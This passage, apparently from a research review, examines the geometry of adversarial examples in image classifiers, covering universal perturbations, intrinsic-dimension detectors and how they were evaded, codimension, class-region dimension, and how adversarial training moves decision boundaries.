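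In the same experiments, the largest eigenvalue was far larger than the others. When its eigenvector was used as a universal perturbation, the fooling rate rose quickly with the perturbation budget. The formula for the experimental covariance matrix subtracts the average gradient direction, although the proof requires keeping it. For a linear classifier, whose gradient direction is the same everywhere, this subtraction would leave only zeros. The task also makes shared directions easier to find, because a classifier with two classes has only one kind of boundary to cross.

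### Shared directions with weights fitted to each image

A universal perturbation fools fewer images than an attack fitted to each one, but fitted attacks transfer less well to other networks. *Linear Modeling of the Adversarial Noise Space* (Patracone, Anquetil and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches in a method called LIMANS. It learns one set of directions from many images, then writes each image's perturbation as a weighted sum of those directions, with only the weights changing between images. With one direction, this is close to a universal perturbation. With as many independent directions as input dimensions, it places no restriction on the attacker.

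Patracone and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet the method produces effective perturbations for individual images, and that these transfer well between networks. *A Theoretically Grounded Extension of Universal Attacks from the Attacker's Viewpoint* describes a related method that learns a set of universal perturbations and picks one for each image instead of combining them. The paper also gives a theoretical bound on how well the set will fool a network on new images.

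These methods choose shared directions by how well they fool the network, whereas the singular-vector experiment chose them by how well they summarise perturbations already found. How much their success shows depends on how many directions they use. On CIFAR-10, a random 307-dimensional subspace already contains perturbations that reach the boundary within about three times the shortest distance, so a learned subspace of that size would have to reach it at a considerably shorter distance to show that images share directions.

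Liu and Canu (2025), in *The data-driven transferable adversarial space*, use a similar model. They learn the directions with a greedy algorithm and apply a nonlinear projection after the weighted sum. They find that the space learned on one network also works on others, and that the space learned on an ordinary network is a subset of the one learned on a robust network. They infer from this that the data distribution is the underlying cause of adversarial examples.

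That reading is plausible and fits the evidence from Tramèr and colleagues that transfer depends on what networks learn from their data. But networks trained on the same images usually also have similar designs and training methods, which could produce shared directions too. A stronger test would change only the data and check whether the shared directions change with it.

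## Measuring the dimension of a region instead of counting directions

Research on adversarial examples also uses "dimension" for quantities other than a count of orthogonal directions. One is the intrinsic dimension of the data, which *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) defines as the smallest number of variables that can describe them. The input space of CIFAR-10 has 3,072 dimensions, but estimates of the intrinsic dimension of a single class of images run from about 10 to 24. A local dimension describes how the data spread out around one input. The dimension of a class region describes the spread of all the inputs that a network assigns to a class, including unrecognizable ones. A result about one of these quantities does not by itself establish anything about the others or about the number of adversarial directions.

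### Dimension around a single point

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is a measure of dimension based on how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. Doubling the radius multiplies the area of a disc by four, the volume of a ball by eight, and the volume of an m-dimensional ball by 2^m. If data points fill the space evenly, the number of neighbours grows by the same factor, so counting them at two radii gives m.

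Let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of the input, and F′(r) its rate of growth. The LID at radius r is

r F′(r) / F(r)

which is the percentage growth in F for each 1% growth in the radius. The LID of the point is the limit as r shrinks to zero. If F is proportional to r^m, the formula gives m at every radius.

Nobody knows F for real images, so researchers estimate the LID from the distances r₁, …, r_k to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order:

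LID ≈ −1 / [average of log(rᵢ/r_k) over i = 1, …, k]

Neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of 1.7. In a high-dimensional space, most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so the neighbours are all at nearly the same distance. The logarithms of the distance ratios are then close to zero, and the estimate is high.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) argued in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that adversarial examples should have a high LID. They reasoned that normal images lie on a surface of few dimensions, while an attack can change every pixel and so push an image off that surface into a region with many more dimensions. However, they estimated LID using only normal images as neighbours, and they measured distances between a network's activations rather than between pixels.

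A high estimate of this kind can arise just because the input is far from the data compared with the gaps between data points, so it does not give the dimension of an adversarial region. Suppose the four neighbours above lie on a flat sheet through the input, and the input then moves 10 units perpendicular to the sheet. The distances become 10.05, 10.20, 10.44 and 10.77, and the estimate rises from 1.7 to 26, even though the calculation uses no information about an adversarial region.

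### A detector and its defeat

Ma and colleagues tested whether LID could tell adversarial images from normal ones. They took normal images in batches of 100 and made two copies of each image, one adversarial and one with random noise of the same size. They estimated each image's LID at every layer of the network from its 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in the normal batch. They trained a logistic regression on these estimates to pick out the adversarial images.

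The detector's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random adversarial image above a random normal or noisy one, so guessing gives 50%. Against the strongest attack tested, an optimisation method by Carlini and Wagner, the AUC was 99.24% on MNIST and 98.94% on CIFAR-10. Against an attack that takes a single gradient step, it was 82.38% on CIFAR-10. A detector trained only on single-step examples still reached between 82% and 94% on four other attacks.

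On CIFAR-10, LID began to distinguish adversarial images from normal ones only in the fully connected layers near the end of the network, and did so clearly only at the final output. It did not separate the two kinds of image in input space, where adversarial subspaces lie.

Ma and colleagues also attacked their own detector by adding a penalty for high LID to the attack's objective. When the detector used LID from every layer, this attack failed on all 1,000 images from each dataset. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argued that the attack failed because its search got stuck. The penalty's gradient points towards the image's current neighbours, which are often not the neighbours it would have after a successful attack.

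Athalye and colleagues evaded the detector without targeting it. They attacked the undefended network until it assigned high confidence to the wrong class. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.015, about half the usual one, accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector classified 97% of the adversarial images as normal, compared with 98% of unmodified test images.

A likely reason is that an image just across the boundary has neighbours from more than one class, while an image deep inside the wrong class has neighbours mostly from that class, as a normal image would. This can't be the whole explanation, because one of the attacks in the original tests ran for 50 steps, well past the boundary, and the detector still had an AUC above 99% against it on every dataset.

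The detector still missed many high-confidence examples after being trained on them. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, trained and tested detectors on the same attack at the same confidence level. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate for the Carlini and Wagner attack fell from 89% at the lowest confidence to 40% at the highest. Training on a mixture of confidence levels lowered the rate for the lowest-confidence examples to 45%. Adversarial images made using a different network were also hard to detect. On MNIST, the highest-confidence images of this kind fooled the target network about 98% of the time, and the detector flagged only 31% of them.

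These results show that adversarial examples need not have a high LID. Athalye and colleagues suggested that high LID may be a by-product of certain attacks. LID still carries some information, since Lu and colleagues found AUCs of about 82% for the most confident examples on CIFAR-10. The undetected images had LID values on the normal side of the detector's dividing line, but those values may still have differed from those of normal images. Ma and colleagues had proposed LID as a way to study adversarial examples, and the detector was a demonstration.

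Researchers still use LID for that purpose. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) applies it layer by layer to speech models, and *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) applies it to prompts for language models. *GradID* (2025) starts from the opposite hypothesis, that adversarial examples have a lower intrinsic dimension, but it measures the dimension of the loss gradients with respect to the network's weights. Whether adversarial examples have a high or low dimension therefore depends on the space and neighbours chosen.

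### Directions away from the data

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) related vulnerability to codimension, the dimension of the input space minus that of the data. A circle has codimension 1 on a sheet of paper, where a point can leave it only by moving inwards or outwards, and codimension 2 in a room, where the point can also move up or down. If a class of CIFAR-10 images had 20 dimensions, its codimension would be 3,052.

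Each class can be modelled as a smooth k-dimensional surface, or manifold, in a d-dimensional space. An accurate classifier has to be right on the manifold, while a robust one has to be right throughout a d-dimensional tube of radius ε around it. Natural training supplies examples only on the manifold, so it barely restricts the classifier's behaviour in the other d − k directions.

Adversarial training supplies a ball of radius ε around each training point. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that n such balls fill at most this fraction of the tube:

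[π^(k/2) Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1)] × n ε^k / V

where V is the manifold's k-dimensional volume and Γ extends the factorial to fractions. For two-dimensional data, the term in brackets is just 2π/d. One of their test datasets, PLANES, consists of two parallel squares of side 20, with 450 training points in total. Balls of radius 1 around these points cover both squares completely. In 100 dimensions they fill at most 3.5% of the tube, and in 500 dimensions at most 0.7%.

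The theorem does not cover the rest of the tube, where a network could well classify points correctly. The experiments address this by adversarially training networks on PLANES with ε = 1, half the distance between the squares. Attacks smaller than 1 still succeeded, and the attack size needed to fool the networks fell as codimension rose. Increasing the training set to 6,498 points helped but did not remove the problem.

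A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training point, made no errors on the same attacks with only 450 points. High codimension therefore provides room for adversarial examples but does not force a classifier to have them. (Nearest-neighbour classification is no general cure. On MNIST, an attack designed for it did fool it, often by making the digit resemble another one.)

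Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured whether adversarial perturbations point away from the data. Their other dataset, CIRCLES, has two concentric circles in a space with extra dimensions. In codimension 10, 97% of perturbations were within 10° of perpendicular to the circle, compared with about 41% of random directions. In codimension 500, 93% of perturbations were, but almost every direction in such a space is nearly perpendicular to a given curve, so more than 99.9% of random directions were too. The measurement is therefore good evidence in low codimension but almost none in the high codimensions that the argument is about.

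Some adversarial examples lie on the data manifold, at least as a generative network models it. Athalye and colleagues searched for adversarial digits among the images such a network could produce, and always found one. The change needed was 1.46 times as large as in an unrestricted search. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* cites later work that treats on-manifold examples as ordinary generalisation errors. On that view, codimension would have to explain only the off-manifold examples.

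### More pixels, smaller changes per pixel

Other explanations start from the dimension of the input space or of the data. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied a synthetic dataset of two concentric spheres and proved a bound that links any classifier's error rate to the average distance from a data point to the nearest error. In the 500-dimensional version, the data had codimension 1, so a large number of directions away from the data could not have caused the vulnerability.

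Later theorems extended this kind of argument to the cube of possible images. If a region fills at least half of a cube with sides of length 1, at most a fraction e^(−πε²) of the cube is farther than ε from that region. For ε = 1, this is about 4% in any number of dimensions. By comparison, two random points in the CIFAR-10 cube are typically 22.6 apart. If a class fills less than half of the cube, the other classes fill more than half, so nearly every point is within a short distance of a different prediction.

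The argument works only if images are spread fairly evenly through the cube, and Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that they are not. They drew the tightest box they could around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary most. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the box's volume was about e^(−0.8n) at 32 × 32 pixels and e^(−2.9n) at 96 × 96, where n is the number of values in an image. With classes this concentrated, the theorem's lower bound on the chance of an adversarial example is negative and therefore uninformative.

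They then measured the effect of dimension directly by shrinking the same images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so that the input dimension ranged from 12,288 to 480,000 while the subject stayed the same. They trained 192 networks across these four sizes, three datasets, four network designs and four kinds of training or defence. For each network, they found the mean squared change per input value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

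As resolution rose, the required change fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20 for the most robust networks. The table gives the reported figures as brightness levels (their square roots) and as total ℓ2 length.

| Most robust network at each resolution | Typical change per value, 64 → 400 pixels | ℓ2 length, 64 → 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 → 1.7 levels | 2.9 → 4.6 |
| Food photographs | 4.5 → 1.9 levels | 2.0 → 5.2 |
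| AI-generated images, by generator | 2.2 → 0.4 levels | 0.9 → 1.2 |

Adversarial examples became easier to make in that each value had to change less. They were still farther away in ℓ2 length, the usual measure of boundary distance, because there were 39 times as many values to change. The exceptions were two of the naturally trained networks on the AI-generated images, for which the ℓ2 length fell by 35% and 45%. Comparing the change per value is still reasonable, because if a network responded to an enlarged image exactly as it did to the small one, enlarging the perturbation too would keep the change per value constant. The measured change per value fell well below that level.

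Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues don't settle whether the cause is geometry, the distribution of images or the design of the networks. One of the four designs they tested resizes every image to 224 × 224 before processing it, and the change needed to fool it also shrank at each increase in resolution. The trend therefore doesn't depend on the network itself receiving more values.

Forcing a network to give a particular wrong answer was only moderately harder than causing any error. For the most robust networks, it took 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared change on average, which made the change about 1.5 to 2 times as long. Every class's region must therefore pass fairly close to most images.

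### The region a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure those regions. For a class c, they take the set of all possible images to which the network gives a probability above 90% for c, including images that mean nothing to a person. They call this set a perceptual manifold, though "class region" is a plainer name. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) had already studied the effective dimension of such high-confidence regions.

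Strictly, every non-empty class region has the full 3,072 dimensions, in robust and naturally trained networks alike. A network's scores vary continuously, so each point in the region has a small ball of other points in the region around it. Salvatore and colleagues instead estimate how widely a sample of points from the region spreads.

Each point starts as an image of uniform random noise. Gradient steps then raise the log-probability of the class, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1, until the probability passes 90%. The researchers collected up to a million points per class and applied two measures to them.

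The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, …, λ_D of the sample along its principal directions, which are the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix:

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

Equal variances in three directions and none elsewhere give 3. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18, or 2, because one direction has most of the variance. The measure ignores curvature, so a circle scores 2 even though one number is enough to locate a point on it.

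The two-nearest-neighbour estimate would give 1 for the circle. For each point, it takes the ratio μ of the distance to the second-nearest neighbour to the distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, the probability that this ratio exceeds μ is μ^(−d). Half of the points on a line have a ratio above 2, but in ten dimensions the halfway value is 1.07. With the N ratios in ascending order, the estimate of d is

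−Σ log μᵢ log(1 − i/N) / Σ (log μᵢ)², summed over i = 1, …, N − 1

The sample size needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with d. The estimates for class regions were still rising at a million points, so Salvatore and colleagues treat them as lower bounds.

| CIFAR-10 | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
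| Naturally trained network, 0% robust accuracy | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Network with 43% robust accuracy | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | at least 295 to at least 470 |
| Most robust networks, class average | about 250 | about 150 |

The same contrast appeared at higher resolution, where a naturally trained ImageNet network had class regions with a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, both measures fell as robust accuracy rose. A few samples from the class regions of the most robust networks were also recognisable. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, samples from the deer, dog and horse regions resembled those animals, and the regions had participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140. Samples from regions with high ratios looked like noise.

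Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a network cannot become robust unless the dimension of its class regions falls towards that of natural images. The network with 43% robust accuracy fits this conclusion poorly. Its robust accuracy is more than half the best on record, yet the participation ratio of its frog region had fallen by barely 1%. Most of the fall in dimension comes between 43% and 71% robust accuracy.

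### The ellipsoid model

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues model a class region as a solid ellipsoid of d dimensions placed at random in the D-dimensional cube. They ask how far a random image is from it. The difference between two random images has a variance of 1/6 in each coordinate. In the D − d dimensions that the ellipsoid lacks, nothing shortens this difference, so those dimensions contribute (D − d)/6 to the squared distance. Within the ellipsoid's own d dimensions, the image is about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers part of that. The expected squared distance is therefore about

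(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. With few dimensions, the result is about 500, nearly the same as for two random images. With radii spread evenly between 6 and 30, chosen to match the estimated volume of a naturally trained network's region, their simulation gives about 50 when d reaches 3,072. (The formula gives only about 11 there, because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere.)

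The model shows how a region with more dimensions can lie closer to everything, but its distances are much larger than those of adversarial examples. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while even the farthest corner of the usual attacker's cube is only 1.74 from the image. Real class regions, unlike those in the model, also have all 3,072 dimensions, so a region with a low participation ratio is thin in many directions but still has some width in each.

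In real networks, Salvatore and colleagues measured how far each noise image moved before reaching the class region. The average squared distance was about 600 for the regions with the lowest participation ratios and fell towards zero for those with the highest. They present this as confirming a second prediction, the first being the link between dimension and robust accuracy.

### Samples that begin as noise

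The two findings may not be independent, because both come from the same noise images. If the images barely move before the network is confident, the final sample has almost the same spread as the starting noise. Uniform noise has equal variance in every direction, so its participation ratio is as high as possible. For N samples of pure noise in D dimensions, the ratio is about D/(1 + D/N). With a million samples, this gives 3,063 for CIFAR-10, compared with about 3,060 for the naturally trained network. For ImageNet, the formula gives about 131,000, and the reported figure is "over 130,000". A rough calculation also puts the two-nearest-neighbour estimate for pure noise a little below 500.

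Other results in the paper fit this reading. The samples from naturally trained networks have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise, and their variances cluster around 0.1, close to uniform noise's variance of 1/12. In a test with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the class region for a string of gibberish had the same dimension as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

As controls, Salvatore and colleagues check how the estimates change with the number of samples, and for the truck class they repeat the distance measurement starting from natural images of other classes. Those distances were slightly shorter than the ones from noise and varied between networks in the same way. But they do not repeat the dimension measurement from natural images, and they give no participation ratio for the starting noise alone.

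Their distance control suggests how the missing experiment would turn out. If natural images also barely move before a naturally trained network classifies them as trucks, the resulting samples should have nearly the same participation ratio as the natural images, which is tiny compared with 3,060. Yet these samples would lie in the same class region as the ones that started from noise. A participation ratio near 3,060 therefore reflects the starting points at least as much as the region. The solid finding for naturally trained networks is that almost any noise image has, for each class, a nearby image that the network confidently assigns to that class.

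The lower figures for robust networks are more informative. Random noise has a total variance of 256, so a squared movement of 600 is large enough to reshape the sample completely. But a large movement does not by itself reduce the participation ratio, since shifting every image identically leaves the variances unchanged. The images must have moved in ways that concentrate their differences in fewer directions, and this concentration depends on the network.

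However, a 90% threshold is stricter for robust networks than for naturally trained ones. Robust networks typically give their correct answers on CIFAR-10 test images a probability of only 60% to 70%, while naturally trained ones often exceed 95%. At that threshold, a naturally trained network's class region includes many real photographs, while a robust network's excludes most of them. The search therefore has to find a more extreme image in a robust network, which could by itself increase the distance and change the spread. Some robust networks also needed momentum or added noise for the search to succeed. Running the search from both noise and photographs, with a threshold set to each network's usual confidence, would separate these effects from a real difference in the shape of the regions.

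## How adversarial training changes the distance and number of adversarial directions

If adversarial training fully achieved its aim, no training image would have any adversarial directions within the budget. Training could fall short by moving the whole boundary outwards but not far enough, or by removing most of the adversarial directions but leaving a few.

### What a more distant boundary does to the count

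The flat-boundary formula gives (ε/r)² adversarial directions for a budget ε and a distance r to the boundary. At a fixed budget, the count falls with the square of the distance and reaches zero once r exceeds ε. A moderate increase in distance can therefore cause a sharp drop in the count, even if training did not target any particular direction.

Adversarial training should also shrink the gradient of the loss, because a small change to the image raises the loss more where the gradient is large. If the loss is roughly linear between the image and the decision boundary, halving the gradient's length reduces the number of adversarial directions as much as doubling the distance to the boundary does. If it isn't, the boundary can be close to the image even when the gradient there is small.

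The formula doesn't apply to nearest-boundary directions, whose number depends on how the boundary bends, but their counts can be compared across budgets. If training doubled the distance from an image to the boundary in every direction, the image would have exactly as many adversarial directions within a budget of 1 as it previously had within 0.5. If training removed adversarial directions instead, the count would stay low at larger budgets too. Both changes would lower the count at the original budget, so telling them apart requires measurements at several budgets.

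Part of the difference in boundary distance between the two kinds of training may arise because natural training moves the boundary closer to the images. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the average boundary distance falls clearly during natural training, until many training and test images lie close to the boundary. Under adversarial training the distance also falls, but it falls less and starts later. On this account, adversarial training partly prevents the loss of distance that natural training causes.

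### An early test that found little change

The first measurement was discouraging because adversarial training left the boundary close enough for the attacker to cross. Tramèr and colleagues compared the boundaries of an undefended MNIST network and an adversarially trained one along the undefended network's gradient direction. The boundaries were 0.63 apart on average, compared with 0.32 when neither network had a defence. The undefended network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the digit, so even if the trained network's boundary was farther out for every digit, its average distance was only about 2.27. The attacker's perturbations had a length of 5. The flat-boundary formula gives four adversarial directions at a distance of 2.27, compared with six for the undefended target.

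The true improvement may have been even smaller. The gap is an absolute difference, so it also includes digits for which the trained network's boundary was nearer. The trained network's boundary could also be closer in a direction other than the one measured.

The original form of adversarial training, by Goodfellow and colleagues, perturbs each training image with a single gradient step. Networks trained this way resist the same attack when it is applied to them directly. Tramèr and colleagues attributed this resistance to gradient masking, in which a defence leaves the decision boundary roughly where it was but damages the gradient that attacks rely on. An attacker can get around this by computing the perturbation from an undefended network's gradient and applying it to the defended network.

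Single-step training makes masking possible because the attack checks only one point for each image. Suppose the loss along the gradient direction rises steeply to a ridge halfway to the edge of the budget and then drops again. The attack computes the gradient at the image, moves the full distance in one step, and lands beyond the ridge, where the loss is low. The training loss is therefore low, even though every image on the ridge is misclassified. An attack with several short steps recomputes the gradient after each one, so it can stop on the ridge, and the next weight update will then lower the loss there.

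Later work has observed this failure during training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reports a single-step training run in which accuracy against a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training images). The network still resisted the single-step attack, so the training loop showed no sign of the failure. *SORA* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which accuracy under single-step attacks rises rapidly as accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to zero.

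Single-step training can still work if the gradient stays informative. *SORA* lists remedies that include starting the attack from a random point, encouraging gradients to agree throughout the perturbation budget, and adjusting the step size during training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the collapse to gradients that concentrate in a few pixel values, and changes the norm of the training attack in response. With added noise and a term that encourages consistent outputs, its method reaches 49.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

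Johnson and Rim note that multi-step adversarial training has consistently withstood attacks designed to break it, whereas many published defences relied on obfuscated gradients and failed once attackers took this into account. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) call robustness "true" only if the defence moves the boundary away from the data, and "false" if it merely blocks one attack or hides the vulnerable features.

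Gradient masking can also distort measurements of distance, because searches for the nearest boundary follow gradients. If training damages the gradients, the search will overestimate the distance more for the defended network than for the undefended one, and the boundary will seem to have moved farther away when it hasn't. Before-and-after comparisons are therefore most reliable for defences that have survived strong attacks.

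### Ten directions before and after training

Paiton and colleagues applied their nearest-boundary search to naturally and adversarially trained versions of the same network. Other groups had released the adversarially trained versions, which used an ℓ2 training budget of 0.5. The average shortest distances agreed with earlier measurements, so a failed search is unlikely to explain the main result.

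For ResNet-50, the table gives how many of the same 100 CIFAR-10 test images each network misclassified, again calculated from the reported accuracies.

| ℓ2 distance moved | Natural training, 1st direction | Natural training, 10th | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
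| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

At the training budget of 0.5, all 100 images have at least ten adversarial directions in the naturally trained network. In the adversarially trained network, only 28 have any, and only four have at least ten. This row alone is not enough to conclude that training removed nearly all the adversarial dimensions.

But in the last row, at a distance of 2, 97 images have an adversarial direction in the adversarially trained network and 81 have ten. These numbers are close to the naturally trained network's 98 and 89 at a distance of 0.25. The effect of adversarial training therefore looks much more like an eightfold increase in distance than a loss of directions. Paiton and colleagues do not make this comparison, which is calculated from their figures.

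The shorter distances also fit a factor of eight. The naturally trained network misclassified 46 images at a distance of 0.1 along the first direction and 12 along the tenth. At eight times that distance, 0.8, linear interpolation between two rows of the table gives about 47 and 13 for the adversarially trained network.

The same method gives a rough estimate of the median distances. Along the first direction, the median rises from about 0.11 to 0.84, a factor of 7.6. Along the tenth, it rises from about 0.17 to 1.5, a factor of 8.6. The later directions move out slightly more than the first, so training thins them out a little, but this effect is small compared with the overall shift. If the typical shortest perturbation were spread evenly over all the colour values, it would change each one by about half a brightness level before adversarial training and about four after.

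The search starts from scratch on each network, so the tenth direction in one may have nothing in common with the tenth in the other. Larger distances therefore do not mean that the same directions have become longer. The distances increase from one direction to the next at a similar rate in both networks.

The choice of images also makes adversarial training look slightly better than it is. The networks classified all 100 images correctly, so the sample leaves out the 9% of test images that the adversarially trained network gets wrong without any perturbation, compared with about 5% for the naturally trained network.

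### How many directions remain

The search reached its limit of 50 directions for every image in both networks, so any difference in the total number is still unknown.

The adversarially trained network also has too many adversarial directions for a single flat boundary. Its nearest boundary is more than 1 away for 40 of the images, and at least 21 of those images have ten directions within a distance of 2. A flat boundary at a distance of 1 would allow only four, so the boundary probably bends towards these images, as it does in the naturally trained network. This is compatible with the finding that adversarial training flattens the boundary, because a flatter boundary can still bend around an image, just as a circle enlarged eight times is one eighth as curved but still surrounds its centre.

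The adversarially trained network's boundary was also more even between the measured directions. When Paiton and colleagues sampled random mixtures of these directions, the distance to its farthest boundary point was consistently closer to the length of the longest axis than in the naturally trained network. At least 60% of its sampled directions reached the boundary at a valid image, compared with at least 40% for the naturally trained network. The result for the adversarially trained network is somewhat more reliable because fewer boundary points are missing.

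The larger network in the study, WideResNet-70-16, gave similar results, although after adversarial training its distances were greater than the smaller network's. It is also the more robust of the two. The training method mattered far more than the architecture. Both adversarially trained networks date from 2019 or 2020, so the measurements don't cover today's most robust networks, which train on far more data. Those networks presumably have more distant boundaries, but we can infer this from their higher robust accuracy only for the first direction.

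Adversarial training increased the distance to the boundary less than twofold on MNIST's handwritten digits, compared with eightfold on CIFAR-10. At a distance of 2, the adversarially trained MNIST network misclassified 30%, 9% and 4% of the digits along the first three directions, while the naturally trained network misclassified 98%, 81% and 51%. But at a distance of 4, the adversarially trained network's error rates rose to 99%, 90% and 72%, higher than the naturally trained network's at half that distance. The increase may have been smaller on MNIST because the naturally trained network's boundary was already much farther away than on CIFAR-10.

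### What lies across the boundary

As the boundary moves farther away, an attacker needs larger changes, which start to affect what the picture shows. In the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, perturbations became noticeable at around the 20th direction, compared with beyond the 50th in the naturally trained one. The perturbations also seemed more meaningful. For example, boats that the network misclassified as cars had acquired shapes resembling wheels.

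Perturbations of similar length can make one picture ambiguous and leave another clear. Paiton and colleagues show a ship that, after a perturbation of length 1.12, could pass for a car at first glance, and a horse that is still plainly a horse after one of length 1.2. An error on the ship is easier to excuse, but both errors count equally in the table.

The classes on the other side of the boundary also became more varied. For each original class, Paiton and colleagues recorded which wrong classes the first 50 directions led to and computed the entropy of that distribution. Entropy is zero if every direction leads to the same wrong class and highest if the directions spread evenly over all nine. The average entropy over the ten original classes rose from 1.52 to 1.70 in ResNet-50. If they used natural logarithms, this is equivalent to an increase from about 4.6 equally common wrong classes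 to 5.5.

The rise was smaller in the WideResNet, from 1.59 to 1.66. Entropy fell for birds and ships in both networks, and also for cars and cats in the WideResNet. Cats had one of the largest rises in ResNet-50 but the largest fall in the WideResNet. With only ten images per class, such differences could easily be chance, so the averages are better evidence than the results for individual classes.

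Paiton and colleagues conclude that after adversarial training, the classes near an image depend less on similarity of meaning. This seems to conflict with the wheels on the boats. Both observations can be true if the network changes its answer only when the image contains a recognisable feature of another class, but that feature can come from many classes. However, their impression that the changes are meaningful comes from a few example pictures, not a measurement.

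### Where the boundary moves most

The direction to the nearest boundary differs between networks, so distances measured along it don't show how far the boundary has moved in any fixed direction. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) chose directions in advance using the discrete cosine transform. This transform writes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness (low frequencies) to pixel-level detail (high frequencies). They grouped neighbouring patterns into small subspaces and ran DeepFool inside each to estimate the distance to the boundary.

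In naturally trained networks for MNIST and ImageNet, the decision boundary was close to the inputs in low-frequency directions and far from them in high-frequency ones. For CIFAR-10, the distances were more even across frequencies. On all three datasets, multi-step adversarial training increased the distances, most in the high frequencies.

This is surprising for two reasons. On ImageNet, the boundary in the high frequencies was already much farther away than the length of the training perturbations, so the training objective didn't require it to move. On CIFAR-10, the boundary moved most in the high frequencies, even though the perturbations from the training attack had hardly any high-frequency content.

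Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute this to a change in which features the network uses. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed. Its boundary moved farther away in those frequencies, yet it lost only about three percentage points of accuracy on the original images. An ordinary network was only 27.45% accurate on the filtered images, so it evidently depended on fine detail that it could have done without. Adversarial training may make a network stop using such detail, which would move the boundary farther away along all the directions that carried it.

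In an experiment on synthetic data, moving the training points by a fraction of a unit along one direction completely changed the network's decision boundary along another. Each point had 100 coordinates, and the classes could be separated along either of two orthogonal directions. Along the first, they lay on opposite sides of zero, at an adjustable distance. Along the second, they alternated in widely spaced bands. The network used the bands and almost ignored the first direction when the classes were less than 0.2 from zero, but switched abruptly to the first direction when they were more than 0.5 from zero.

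The experiments with filtered images are good evidence that boundary distance depends on the features a network uses. The synthetic example shows only that a small change in the data can cause a sudden switch. It is plausible that adversarial training works through such switches in image networks, and the frequency measurements support this interpretation but do not prove it.

A further experiment may help explain why adversarial training protects test images less well than training images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 network with 90% accuracy and continued training it after replacing 100 of the training images with correctly labelled adversarial versions. The boundary moved sharply away from those 100 images in the directions of the original attacks. It changed much less around 1,000 unmodified training images, and test accuracy stayed at 90%. If the boundary can move around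 some images and not others, a network can learn to resist attacks on its training set without becoming equally robust on other images.

### Training against a few chosen directions

If adversarial training works by making the network less sensitive, penalising its response along only the most harmful directions might be enough. Johnson and Rim tried this on MNIST with a small set of directions computed separately for each image. Their construction starts from the ReLU, which replaces the negative entries of a vector z with zeros. The result is the average of z and |z|, the vector of absolute values of z's entries. Since z and |z| have the same length, a reflection maps one to the other, and a single direction specifies that reflection. For a ReLU network with L layers, at most L − 1 directions in input space therefore describe how the network's response to a given image differs from a fixed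 linear map plus a constant.

These few directions accounted for much of the vulnerability. When Johnson and Rim removed the components of adversarial perturbations along these directions, the attack's success rate fell from 28.01% to 9.20%. Removing the components in a random subspace of the same dimension lowered it only to 25.42%.

They then trained networks with a penalty on the response along these directions, recomputing the directions for each input, without searching for adversarial examples. These networks were as robust as those from 40-step adversarial training for perturbations up to 1.2% of the image's norm, and as robust as those from three-step training up to 2%. Multi-step training was better for larger perturbations. A typical MNIST digit has a norm of about 9, so the two limits are lengths of only about 0.1 and 0.2.

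Johnson and Rim expected this limit, because their directions describe the network only very close to the image. A larger perturbation switches some of the network's units on or off, so its response depends on different directions. Directions computed at the starting point don't account for these changes, but a multi-step attack can follow them.

### Different attacks become more alike

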